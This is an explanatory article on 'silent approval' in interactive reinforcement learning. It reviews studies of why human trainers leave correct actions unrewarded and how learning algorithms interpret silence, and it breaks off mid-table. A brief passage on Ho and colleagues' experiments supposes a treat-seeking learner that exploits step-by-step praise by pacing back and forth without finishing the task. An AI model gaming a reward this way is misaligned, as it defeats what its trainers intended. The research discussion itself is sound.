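# Silent approval: why human trainers often leave correct behaviour without feedback, and what that does to a learning agent

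## What is silent approval, and why must a learning agent interpret it?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person (the trainer) teaches a computer program or robot (the learner) by watching it act and telling it which actions were good or bad. The learner changes its behaviour in response. The trainer does not have to write code or know how to solve the task. Being able to assess the result of an action is enough, according to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Silent approval occurs when the trainer sees the learner do something right and sends no signal. The learner's algorithm then receives no feedback on the action, just as it would if the trainer had disapproved without sending a signal or had looked away.

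### The training loop

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers and paid online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog stands in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat comes in from one of twelve points, three along each edge, and the dog runs towards one of the four edges. The dog chases the rat away if it runs to the rat's edge; otherwise the rat enters the field and disappears. The trainer can press reward, press punish, or do nothing before the next rat arrives. Each session starts with an untrained dog and ends when the trainer presses a button to signal that training is complete.

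The *state* is what the learner can observe of its situation at a given moment. For the dog, it is the point where the rat appears, so there are 12 states. An *action* is something the learner can do, here running to one of the four edges. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. With four actions in each of 12 states, there are 4^12 possible policies, or about 16.8 million, and only one sends the dog to the correct side every time. *Explicit feedback* is any signal the trainer sends.

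*Value* takes a little more explaining. It is a numerical estimate of how good an action is, and it usually includes what comes afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey of the field, write the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The sum covers every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, and V(s′) is the total reward the learner can expect from s′ onward if it follows its policy. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. In most tasks the second term differs between actions, but in the dog task the dog's run doesn't affect where the next rat appears, so the term is the same for all four edges and only the immediate reward separates a good action from a bad one.

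In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function R is a formula that a programmer writes before learning starts. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of Pac-Man in which the agent earns 10 points for eating a food pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 when a ghost kills it and 1 at each time step. Such a function returns a number at every step, and when that number is zero, the programmer intended it to be zero.

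Human trainers give feedback much less regularly. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a reward function rewards correct behaviour every time, whereas people become less and less likely to praise behaviour that has settled. Experiments in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) likewise found that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy, a dependence that a fixed formula R(s, a) cannot express. When a trainer gives no feedback, no programmer has decided beforehand what value that silence should have.

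Trainers may also stay silent because the system limits the feedback they can give. Najar and Chetouani list systems that accept a number between −1 and 1, systems that accept "correct" or "wrong", and one that accepts only words of praise such as "Good!" and "Bravo!". If praise is the only signal available, the trainer can mark an error only by staying silent.

Loftin and colleagues use "implicit feedback" for the absence of a button press, but *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) uses it for facial expressions, tone of voice and head gestures. A trainer who smiles and presses nothing therefore gives implicit feedback in both senses. Here, *silence* means a moment when the trainer could have sent explicit feedback but did not, whatever the reason. *Silent approval* is silence after an action that the trainer judged correct.

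### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues classify trainers by whether they give explicit feedback after more than half of correct actions, and whether they do so after more than half of incorrect ones. This gives four training strategies. Their volunteers used all four, though at very unequal rates.

| Training strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | What silence suggests |
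|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually reward | usually punishment | little, if lapses are equally common on both sides |
| Reward-focused | usually reward | usually silence | the action was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | usually silence | usually punishment | the action was right |
| Inactive | usually silence | usually silence | little or nothing |

Suppose that Ana only punishes mistakes, while Ben only rewards successes. A rat comes from the left. Ana's dog runs left, and she presses nothing. Ben's dog runs to the top of the screen, and he presses nothing either. Each program records the state, the action and the lack of a press. Ana's dog should do the same again and Ben's dog should not, but neither record shows whether the silence meant approval. The silences mean different things because Ana would have punished her dog for running the wrong way, while Ben would have rewarded his for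 running left.

The two silences also give the agent different amounts of information. If both trainers are perfectly consistent, Ana's silence identifies the correct edge for that state, because only one edge can be right, while Ben's silence rules out one edge and leaves three. Real trainers press wrong buttons and forget to press at all, so in practice silence only makes an edge more or less likely to be right.

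The division at one half is also fairly coarse. A trainer who stays silent after 45% of correct actions and 5% of incorrect ones counts as balanced. But if the dog is right half the time, nine out of ten of that trainer's silences follow a correct action. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer they class as balanced may still lean to one side.

The meaning of silence can also change. One of their participants began by rewarding every correct run and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded correct runs at random as the dog improved. Silence was at first a fairly good sign of error, but later it was not. Cederborg and colleagues changed the meaning deliberately, through instructions. They told some participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had made no mistake, and that they should press the "correct" button only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action. They told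 the others that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. Under the first set of instructions, silence covers moves that are good enough but perhaps not the best, a judgement that a simple choice between right and wrong cannot express.

### Other things that silence can mean

All four strategies assume that the trainer has watched the action and formed an opinion of it. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, object that interactive methods typically assume continuous supervision, which is unlikely for a robot working in a home over a long period. Their own robot pushed a cup across a table, waited for someone to click "Good" or "Bad", and after a timeout assumed that no response was coming. A timeout doesn't show whether the person is satisfied or has left the room. In their simulations, even the attentive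 teacher answers only 90% of the time, to allow for people who miss an action while watching.

A trainer may also watch closely but give no feedback because they have no opinion. Cederborg and colleagues gave their participants a practice video partly to introduce them to the problem of commenting on actions that are hard to evaluate. They also used a simulated teacher, a program that had learned one winning way to play and gave feedback by comparison with it. When the program had never encountered a particular move in a particular situation, it gave no feedback, so its silence did not indicate whether the move was good or bad.

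Trainers also fall silent when they are tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) describes designs that give the trainer a limited budget of interactions with the learner, by analogy with a person's limited patience for teaching. Once the budget runs out, the trainer no longer comments on any action, good or bad. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) formally describe feedback as depending on context, which includes the trainer's exhaustion and state of knowledge.

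A late button press can also leave a silence the trainer did not intend. Because people need time to react, Arumugam and colleagues match each signal to what the learner was doing a set number of time steps earlier. In the building game Minecraft, a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for their trainers; an earlier system had used six much shorter steps, totalling 0.2 seconds. The dog's trainer has two seconds before the next rat. If the press comes after that, the run it was meant for gets no feedback, and the next run gets the wrong feedback. "My timing was off on the reward and punishment", one of the volunteers wrote, and Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not correct for this.

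Finally, the trainer may believe the lesson is over. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped giving positive rewards once the learner appeared to have learned the task. Loftin and colleagues add that, when feedback is given in real time, it is not always clear whether a person is still teaching or just watching. In the dog task, the trainer eventually presses the button that ends the session, but may watch any number of runs in silence first.

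Only the cases in which the trainer judged the behaviour correct count as silent approval. A tired trainer who sees the dog run the right way and thinks "right", but cannot be bothered to give feedback, has silently approved. A trainer who was reading a message at the time made no judgement, but the learner receives the same input in both cases.

### What an algorithm can do with a silent step

Whoever programs the learner must choose what happens at a step without feedback, and having nothing happen is one of the few options.

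One way to interpret silence is to score it as zero. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a system by Pilarski and colleagues in which the trainer's signal was worth +0.5 or −0.5 and silence was worth 0. Loftin and colleagues built a comparison algorithm, M+0, that keeps an average for every pair of state and action, with reward as +1, punishment as −1 and silence as 0. The effect of the zero depends on the algorithm. M+0 includes it in the average like any other number. Arumugam and colleagues also code silence as 0, but their basic update multiplies the change in policy by the feedback, so a zero by itself leaves the policy unchanged. Later feedback can still affect the silent steps shortly before it. Reward shaping, where the designer adds the trainer's signal to an existing programmed reward,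 also needs a number for silence because the sum must have a value at every step.

The designer can instead have the algorithm skip silent steps. M−0, the companion of M+0, does this by leaving its averages unchanged when no feedback arrives. Loftin and colleagues modelled it on TAMER, an early and much-cited framework for learning from a trainer's button presses.

Another possibility is to give silence a fixed meaning. The algorithm that Cederborg and colleagues tested makes the difference from skipping easy to see. For each state and action it takes the number of positive verdicts minus the number of negative ones, Δ, and computes the probability that the action is good as

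C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the assumed chance that a single verdict is correct. They set C at 0.7. Before any verdict Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5, and skipping a silent step leaves it there. If silence counts as one positive verdict, the probability rises to 0.7. If silence counts as one negative verdict, it falls to 0.3. Cederborg and colleagues applied all three treatments to the same recorded evaluations.

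A designer can also give silence a fixed meaning by making an assumption about the trainer. SABL, an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues, requires the designer to state the training strategy in advance, and it counts silence for or against an action according to that strategy. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) does something similar with a language model, a program that generates text. The model classifies what users wrote in response to its earlier actions, and its prompt lists simply moving on to the next stage among the signs of positive feedback. The prompt also includes an instruction to lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. Users who move on have still written something, but they have not said whether the earlier action was right.

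The remaining option is to infer what silence means from the trainer's own record. I-SABL, a second algorithm by Loftin and colleagues, starts without being told the trainer's strategy. Once explicit feedback has made the correct edge clear for some of the rat's entry points, the program can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and incorrect runs from those points. It can then use the result to interpret silence at the other entry points.

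### An empirical claim about trainers

Trainers who punish errors and ignore successes are punishment-focused, and their silence is mostly approval. Nothing in the training loop makes people train this way, so whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the trainers and the task.

Silent approval is hard to test for because an experimenter can see whether an action was correct but not whether the trainer thought so. In the dog task, the trainer's judgement should seldom differ from the correct answer. In Pac-Man it can, because there are several ways to win. The simulated teacher recognised only one of them, so it marked as wrong some moves that were sound parts of another.

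Total counts of rewards and punishments can also mislead. Cederborg and colleagues cite a finding that people give more positive than negative reward, which seems to contradict the claim that trainers often leave correct behaviour without feedback. But if a dog runs the right way 80 times out of 100, and its trainer rewards 30 of those runs and punishes all 20 mistakes, rewards outnumber punishments by three to two. The trainer is still punishment-focused, because every mistake gets feedback while 50 correct runs get none. A fair test has to measure the rate of feedback after correct actions separately from the rate after incorrect ones.

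## How often do trainers say nothing when the learner is right?

In the dog task each rat has one correct edge, so an experimenter can count how often a trainer gave no feedback after correct and wrong runs. Loftin and colleagues did this for two studies with volunteers and eight with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They report which of the four training strategies each session fell under, but not how often trainers gave no feedback.

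| Studies | Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, both studies | 227 | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Mechanical Turk, first three studies | 519 | 446 (86%) | 59 (11%) | 4 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
| Mechanical Turk, other five studies | 209 | 167 (80%) | 32 (15%) | 3 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

Of the 955 sessions, 13 (1.4%) were punishment-focused. Including the inactive sessions, trainers stayed silent after most correct runs in 33 sessions (about 3.5%). These counts go against the simple claim that people punish errors and ignore successes. The opposite habit, reward-focused training, was the most common among the volunteers.

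The learner's appearance made little difference. Loftin and colleagues expected people to be less willing to punish a dog, so they had some workers train a robot, a snake or an arrow instead. Punishment-focused sessions were rare with all four: 1 of 178 with the dog, none of 213 with the robot, 2 of 76 with the snake and 1 of 52 with the arrow. A larger bonus also made little difference. Workers earned the bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to comment on everything, but tripling it from $0.25 to $0.75 raised the share of balanced sessions only from 85% to 88%.

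The trainers also seem to have recognised correct runs. When volunteers pressed a button, they pressed the wrong one about 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study. So if a trainer watched a correct run and stayed silent, the silence probably meant approval.

### Limits of the counts

The one-half cutoff applies to the whole session, so it can hide a trainer who gives much less feedback partway through. Suppose the dog runs correctly 40 times in each half of a session. A trainer who rewards 35 of the first 40 runs and 10 of the last 40 has rewarded 45 of 80, or 56%. The session counts as one with frequent feedback on correct runs, although the trainer ignored three in four of them in the second half.

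The share of silences that are approvals also depends on how often the dog is right, not just on the trainer's strategy. A reward-focused trainer might stay silent after 20% of correct runs and 90% of wrong ones. An untrained dog picks the right edge about a quarter of the time, so in 100 runs this trainer would leave about 5 correct runs and 68 wrong ones without feedback. Once the dog is right 90% of the time, the same habits produce 18 silences after correct runs and 9 after wrong ones, so two-thirds of the silences follow a correct run.

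The sessions were also short. Loftin and colleagues chart the average number of runs before volunteers ended a session, and the longer of the two scales stops at 120 runs, or four minutes at one rat every two seconds. Trainers had little reason to keep watching a dog that no longer needed teaching, so if they tend to stop praising at that point, the data from these sessions would mostly not show it.

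Recruitment may have affected the volunteer figures. Some volunteers came from a game design class and a computer science mailing list at North Carolina State University, but others came from a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum. Only four participants in the second volunteer study had no experience of training dogs, and about three-quarters of its sessions began as reward-focused, compared with 44% in the first study. Dog trainers could therefore have kept the punishment-focused count low among volunteers, but they can't explain the equally low count on Mechanical Turk, where Loftin and colleagues did not seek them out.

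A different problem with the Mechanical Turk counts is that they exclude many trainers. To remove workers who did the minimum for their pay, Loftin and colleagues left out sessions in which the learner never got at least half of the 12 entry points right, and sessions that the trainer did not formally end. The snake and arrow studies had 282 participants, but the count includes only 128 sessions, so at least 154 people are missing from it. A worker who presses nothing leaves the learner at about 25% accuracy, so the accuracy rule will usually remove that session. The rule may also have removed some punishment-focused trainers. Loftin and colleagues do not report the strategies used in the excluded sessions, so the true share of silent trainers could be higher than the table suggests.

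### Changes within a session

Loftin and colleagues also split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified each half. In the first study, 84.7% of sessions kept the same strategy throughout. The most common change, in 10 of 144 sessions (6.9%), was from reward-focused to balanced. These trainers kept rewarding correct runs but also started to punish mistakes, possibly to protect behaviour the dog had already learned. One participant, who gave a similar explanation, "allowed for mistakes in the beginning" because the dog was new to the task, gave up to five rewards for a single correct run, and later punished mistakes because the dog had by then learned what to do.

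Trainers who switch to balanced training still reward correct runs, so they haven't moved to silent approval. Very few volunteers stopped commenting on correct runs. Across the two studies, 216 sessions began with feedback after most correct runs, and the trainer had gone silent after most correct runs by the second half in only 5 of them. Another 11 sessions began with silence after most correct runs, and in 4 of those the trainer switched to giving feedback after most of them. These counts also depend on the cutoff at one half. The participant who switched to rewarding at random as the dog improved would not count as having changed if the random rewards still covered more than half of the correct runs.

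### More praise than criticism

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied a longer and harder task. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Trainers dragged the mouse up to give positive feedback or down to give negative feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1, and Sophie kept acting whether or not they gave any. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could finish alone.

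On average, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of their training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that Sophie did more things right as training went on. Several participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on negative feedback because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

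This is good evidence against the idea that people mainly criticise, but it does not measure how often they give no feedback on a correct action. Some of the positive messages did not follow a correct action. Participants could attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 sent positive messages about the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything with it. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these messages as hints about what to pick up next. A trainer could send many such hints and still say nothing when Sophie cracked the eggs into the bowl.

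Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, found a similar preference for praise in the puzzle game Tetris, where the learner had to fit falling pieces into complete rows. Trainers pressed one key to approve of a placement and another to disapprove, and could press up to four times for emphasis. In every condition of two experiments, trainers gave more positive than negative reward per placement on average. This measure adds up repeated presses, so it reflects how strongly people praised as well as how often. It also does not separate good placements from bad ones.

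### Feedback over months

The longest record of trainers going quiet comes from *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001). It describes Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, an online text world where users met and talked. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, or doing nothing. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. Ordinary commands such as "hug" and "spank" also counted as reward or punishment, but with less weight.

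Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Participants in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues were silent far less often, 30% of the time. Most of the silence Cobot met probably had little to do with approval, because LambdaMOO's users had come to chat and nobody had asked them to judge every action. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, and only 15 did so 50 times or more.

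Two of the most active trainers provide better evidence. User M gave feedback 594 times and User S 69 times. M liked roll calls, a word game in which users chime in to agree with a statement, and Cobot learned to choose them for M with probability 0.99. S preferred comments on the mood of the room, which Cobot learned to choose for S with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all nine actions were equally likely. Both users gave less feedback as Cobot learned these preferences. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake.

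Isbell and colleagues plot running averages from the start of the experiment. A running average falls only while new values are below it, so current feedback dropped more steeply than the curves suggest. But the curves do not show how often M and S were in the room, and a user who visited less often would give less feedback without being any more satisfied. M and S may also have become bored, since LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and could tire of a feature they had once enjoyed.

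M and S gave less reward and less punishment over time, so even if satisfaction explains the whole decline, they moved towards the inactive strategy, not the punishment-focused one. The decline also made average reward a misleading measure of Cobot's progress, because the average fell while Cobot's behaviour was coming closer to what these two users wanted.

Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to fall in the cake task too, as people got used to teaching, but it rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many were giving about one or more. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Much of her progress became visible only when she started again after a failure. Training ended when the participant thought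 she had learned enough, so feedback rose while she still needed teaching. M and S, by contrast, could keep giving feedback long after Cobot had learned what they liked.

### Attempts to get more feedback

Knox and colleagues suspected that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the learner was doing reasonably well. In their first Tetris experiment, they told 27 people that their feedback was teaching the learner and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often. A statistical comparison put the odds that the groups did not differ at more than four to one.

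The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, the instructions were to press a key if the learner had made a good or bad move, and participants did so very often. For the second experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to press if they felt it necessary to reward or punish. Feedback became less frequent, even in the group whose learner worked exactly as before. These were separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that some of the silence in any study depends on what the experimenter asked for.

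The second experiment tested whether bad behaviour would restore the trainer's feedback. One group trained a learner that always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. In the second group, the learner chose at random among five options, from the best available placement to the worst, and was more likely to pick a poor one the less feedback it had received over the last few moves. A third group's learner chose in the same way, but based on the feedback given by a trainer in the second group, so its poor moves did not depend on what its own trainer did.

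In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose learners could regularly clear more than ten lines a game, because a deliberately bad move stands out only if the usual moves are good. Among these, the learner that reacted to silence got more feedback than the one that always played its best move. However, the groups had only 10 and 16 trainers, and the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

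The harm was clearer than the benefit. In the full sample, both kinds of misbehaving learner ended up worse at Tetris, even though Knox and colleagues tested them with the misbehaviour switched off. They suggest that the extra feedback may have helped the learner tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help it find the best move. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

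In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues changed what the trainer saw without altering the learner's moves. They analysed data from 51 people who trained a Tetris player online, as often as they liked, for up to a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the learner's "uncertainty", which was low when the current board resembled boards it had already received feedback on.

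Both charts increased total feedback, to about 1.7 times the control group's with the performance chart and 3.9 times with the uncertainty chart. But people also trained for longer, so the totals are a misleading measure of silence. With the performance chart, people trained for about 5.7 times as many moves as the control group, so their feedback per move was only about 30% of the control group's. With the uncertainty chart, they trained for about 2.7 times as many moves and gave roughly 1.4 times as much feedback per move. These are ratios of group averages, so they are approximate, but the performance chart seems to have kept people training without making them comment on a larger share of the moves.

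At the end, learners trained with the performance chart averaged 1,241.8 cleared lines per game, compared with 926.5 in the control group and 645.1 with the uncertainty chart. The differences from the control group were not statistically significant, but Li and colleagues still looked into why the group that gave the most feedback had the weakest learners. Any key press lowered the uncertainty bar on similar boards, whether or not the trainer had an opinion about the move, so people may have pressed keys just to lower the bar.

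To test this idea, Li and colleagues took the control group's records and added random positive or negative feedback to some of the moves that had received none. When they did this for a quarter of those moves, the retrained learners had about the same average uncertainty and final score as those in the uncertainty group. The match was poorer for uncertainty over time, so the simulation does not prove that trainers were pressing keys at random, but it shows that adding arbitrary feedback where there had been none can be enough to produce such a loss.

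Feedback also declined over time in this study, but much more slowly in the group with the uncertainty chart than in the other two. Li and colleagues counted feedback in blocks of 200 moves, so their counts do not distinguish trainers who fell silent from trainers who left. Everyone in the control group had stopped training by about move 2,800.

These studies give little support to the idea that people start out by punishing errors and ignoring successes. There is better evidence that trainers praise less as the learner improves, but most of it comes from long-running training, and in Cobot's case criticism also declined. Feedback after correct and incorrect actions can be separated in the dog task, but the sessions were probably too short to show much decline in praise. A trainer's habits in the first few minutes may therefore be a poor guide to what their silence means later.

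## Why do people stop commenting on what is done right?

A trainer may say nothing about a correct action because they think the learner already knows it was correct, have come to expect correct actions, are tired, or believe that praise does no good. The reason affects what the trainer will do about the next mistake. A satisfied trainer will probably correct it, while a tired one may let it pass.

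### Praise as a message

Whether a trainer can stop praising a correct action depends partly on what the praise is for. Praise meant to tell the learner that the action was correct is no longer needed once the learner knows, but if praise is a reward that makes the action worth repeating, the trainer may have to keep giving it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues call these uses communication and reinforcement, and in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) they tested which one fits the feedback people give.

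In the first experiment, they asked 40 Mechanical Turk workers to help train a school of virtual dogs. Each dog had to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles, and the correct route took four moves. Participants watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

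If every step towards the house earns a treat, a dog that only wants treats will walk back and forth and never go in. A trainer who uses feedback as a reward has to prevent this, either by keeping the rewards for early steps small or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel out those rewards, while a trainer who uses feedback to tell the dog which steps are correct can praise every correct one. Of the 39 participants with usable data, 36 gave feedback that a treat-seeking dog could exploit.

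The labels on the slider do not seem to explain this. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale of physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a scale with only scolding and praise. Thirty-six of the 40 people with the physical scale gave exploitable feedback, as did 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

Another 540 people taught learners that did change in response to feedback. The experiment had three versions: one with dogs that sometimes moved at random, one with dogs that never did, and one with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Some learners maximised total reward, and others treated each signal as evidence of what the trainer wanted. In all three versions, people were better at teaching the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. People did not cut back their praise when a reward-maximising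 learner exploited it. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* supports the same view, finding that people expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no cost to work as well as one that did.

This is good evidence that people use feedback to communicate, although they do not all mean the same thing by it. In the first experiment, 15 participants broadly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a step away from the house, so their praise meant that the dog was allowed on the path.

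Whether people stop repeating a message once the learner no longer needs it is a separate question. In the simplest model of a communicating trainer that Ho and colleagues describe, the trainer rewards actions that match the target behaviour and punishes those that do not. This trainer ignores what the learner already knows, so it would praise the hundredth correct step as readily as the first.

In two further experiments, participants trained a single dog over several game days, and the dog's moves followed a script whatever the participant did. In the longer experiment, with 41 people, the dog improved for four days and then walked the correct route without a mistake for seven. Over the first five days, participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.93.

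Rewards for the steps on the way to the house fell by about 0.05 a day, on a scale where praise was worth 0.5 and treats 1. On day 12 they were still about 0.43. So people who could see that the dog had mastered the route kept praising it, but less warmly. At that rate, rewards would have reached zero about nine days later.

An average of 0.43 does not show how many people fell silent. All 41 might have given slightly less than ordinary praise, or some might have left the slider at "doing nothing" while others kept giving treats. The interface may also have discouraged silence, because participants had to submit a response to each move before seeing the next one.

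People may also hold back praise for a social reason. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer on how learners interpret feedback. When learners thought the teacher did not know their ability, they took praise well and criticism badly. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an easy success implies that the teacher expected little. Ho and colleagues suggest that their model could account for this by making feedback depend on the teacher's belief about the learner's competence as well as on the action. Trainers may carry this habit over from dealing with people, even though a virtual dog can't be offended by low expectations.

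### Measuring an action against what the trainer expected

A trainer may also stop giving feedback because a familiar success no longer seems particularly good. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes an experiment that varied trainers' expectations but kept the action the same. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

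Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. Participants gave feedback on each step with a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. Their responses to the first step of the third walk were as follows.

| The dog's earlier walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
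| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers mildly praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. Feedback after bad walks differed significantly from feedback after alright and good walks (p < 0.01 for both). Individual trainers varied a lot, though. After bad walks the median was well above the mean, so some people must have criticised the step quite strongly even though the dog had improved.

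Trainers' expectations cannot fully explain their feedback. If trainers had judged the step only against the dog's usual behaviour, an alright step from an alright dog should have scored about zero, and the same step from a good dog should have drawn the most criticism. Instead, the average score was lowest for the alright dog, although it did not differ significantly from the good dog's. Trainers seem to have also used the shortest route as a fixed standard. They may also have lost patience with a dog that took the same detour three times.

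The step was also a small mistake, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a dog that already performs well repeats a correct action. The idea that they stop praising it is an extrapolation. If trainers judge each action by how much better or worse it is than the learner's current average performance, a difference known as the advantage, then praise for a correct action should shrink to nothing as the action becomes a habit. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* adds that this would be a sensible way to train, because it leaves the trainer with less to do and removes the need to announce when training has ended.

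In most tasks, a trainer who gives feedback only to tell the learner something new will fall silent at the same point as a trainer who reacts only to surprises. They would differ with a learner that acts correctly without knowing that it is correct, such as a dog that keeps choosing the right edge by luck. The trainer who reacts to surprises would come to expect the right choice and might stop responding to it, but the trainer who wants to inform the dog would still have a reason to praise it. None of these experiments included such a learner, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

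### Effort and fatigue

Praise also takes effort, even if it is only a key press. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* offers fatigue as an alternative explanation for the decline in feedback that earlier studies found. Ho and colleagues leave the effort of teaching out of their models, but they note that a teacher may lose motivation after a long period of little progress.

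A falling rate of feedback is weak evidence for any of these causes, because the rate can fall without any change in the trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer always comments on 40% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. When the learner is right a quarter of the time, the trainer comments on about 78% of all actions. When the learner is right 90% of the time, the trainer comments on 45%. The rate drops because there are fewer mistakes to comment on, even if the trainer is no more tired or satisfied than before.

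Counting feedback on correct actions separately from feedback on mistakes gives some idea of why trainers stop praising. A satisfied trainer should praise less but still respond to errors, whereas a tired or bored one should do less of both. By this test, the two most active users of Cobot look more like tired or bored trainers than satisfied ones, because they gave less punishment as well as less reward.

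However, a trainer who wants to save effort might also drop praise and keep criticism. If a learner is right 90 times in 100, rewarding every success takes 90 presses and punishing every mistake takes 10. If it is right only 25 times in 100, rewarding takes 25 presses and punishing takes 75. A trainer who only wanted to save presses would therefore begin by rewarding successes and switch to punishing mistakes once the learner was right more than half the time.

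The volunteers in the dog task hardly ever switched from mainly rewarding correct actions to mainly punishing mistakes. Across the two studies by Loftin and colleagues, 126 sessions began as reward-focused, and only one of them was punishment-focused in its second half. But pressing a key for a few minutes is not very tiring. The effort saved by not responding to correct actions would matter more to someone who trains a system for months, or who has to write a comment each time.

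Participants in the experiments by Ho and colleagues gave feedback with a slider. Dragging it to a small reward took about as much effort as dragging it to a large one, so tiredness does not easily explain why people would give smaller rewards. It could explain why some might give none, since the slider started at "doing nothing" and a tired participant could leave it there. The longer experiment required at most 78 responses, which makes exhaustion less likely, but participants could easily have become bored with a dog that made no mistakes for seven days.

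A better test would be whether the trainer quickly resumes giving feedback when the learner starts to make mistakes again. If so, the trainer was probably still watching and not too tired to respond. Knox and colleagues came close to this test when they built Tetris learners that misbehaved, but the misbehaviour drew marginally more feedback at best.

### Beliefs about what praise does

Some trainers may hold back praise because they think it makes performance worse. *Regression to the Mean*, a course page, lists the four training strategies that Loftin and colleagues use and connects them with a story told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When Kahneman told flight instructors that praise teaches a skill better than punishment does, an experienced instructor disagreed. According to *Quotation: Kahneman on Contingencies*, the instructor had found that cadets generally flew a manoeuvre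 worse after he praised them for doing it well, and better after he screamed at them for doing it badly.

Kahneman attributed the pattern to regression to the mean. An exceptionally good attempt is usually due partly to luck, which is unlikely to recur, so the next attempt tends to be worse. For the same reason, an exceptionally bad attempt tends to be followed by a better one. Because people usually praise good attempts and criticise bad ones, praise seems to do harm and criticism seems to help, even if neither has any effect.

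Lane, in *Regression Toward the Mean*, gives an example in which everything is luck. Each of 25 people predicts 12 flips of a fair coin, and in his simulation one of them gets 10 right. The best guess for that person's next score is still 6. Now add an instructor who mistakes these scores for skill. He praises anyone who gets 8 or more right, scolds anyone who gets 4 or fewer, and says nothing to the rest. Everyone then predicts another 12 flips. Over many repetitions, the average scores would be these:

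| First score | Share of people | Instructor's response | Average first score | Average next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
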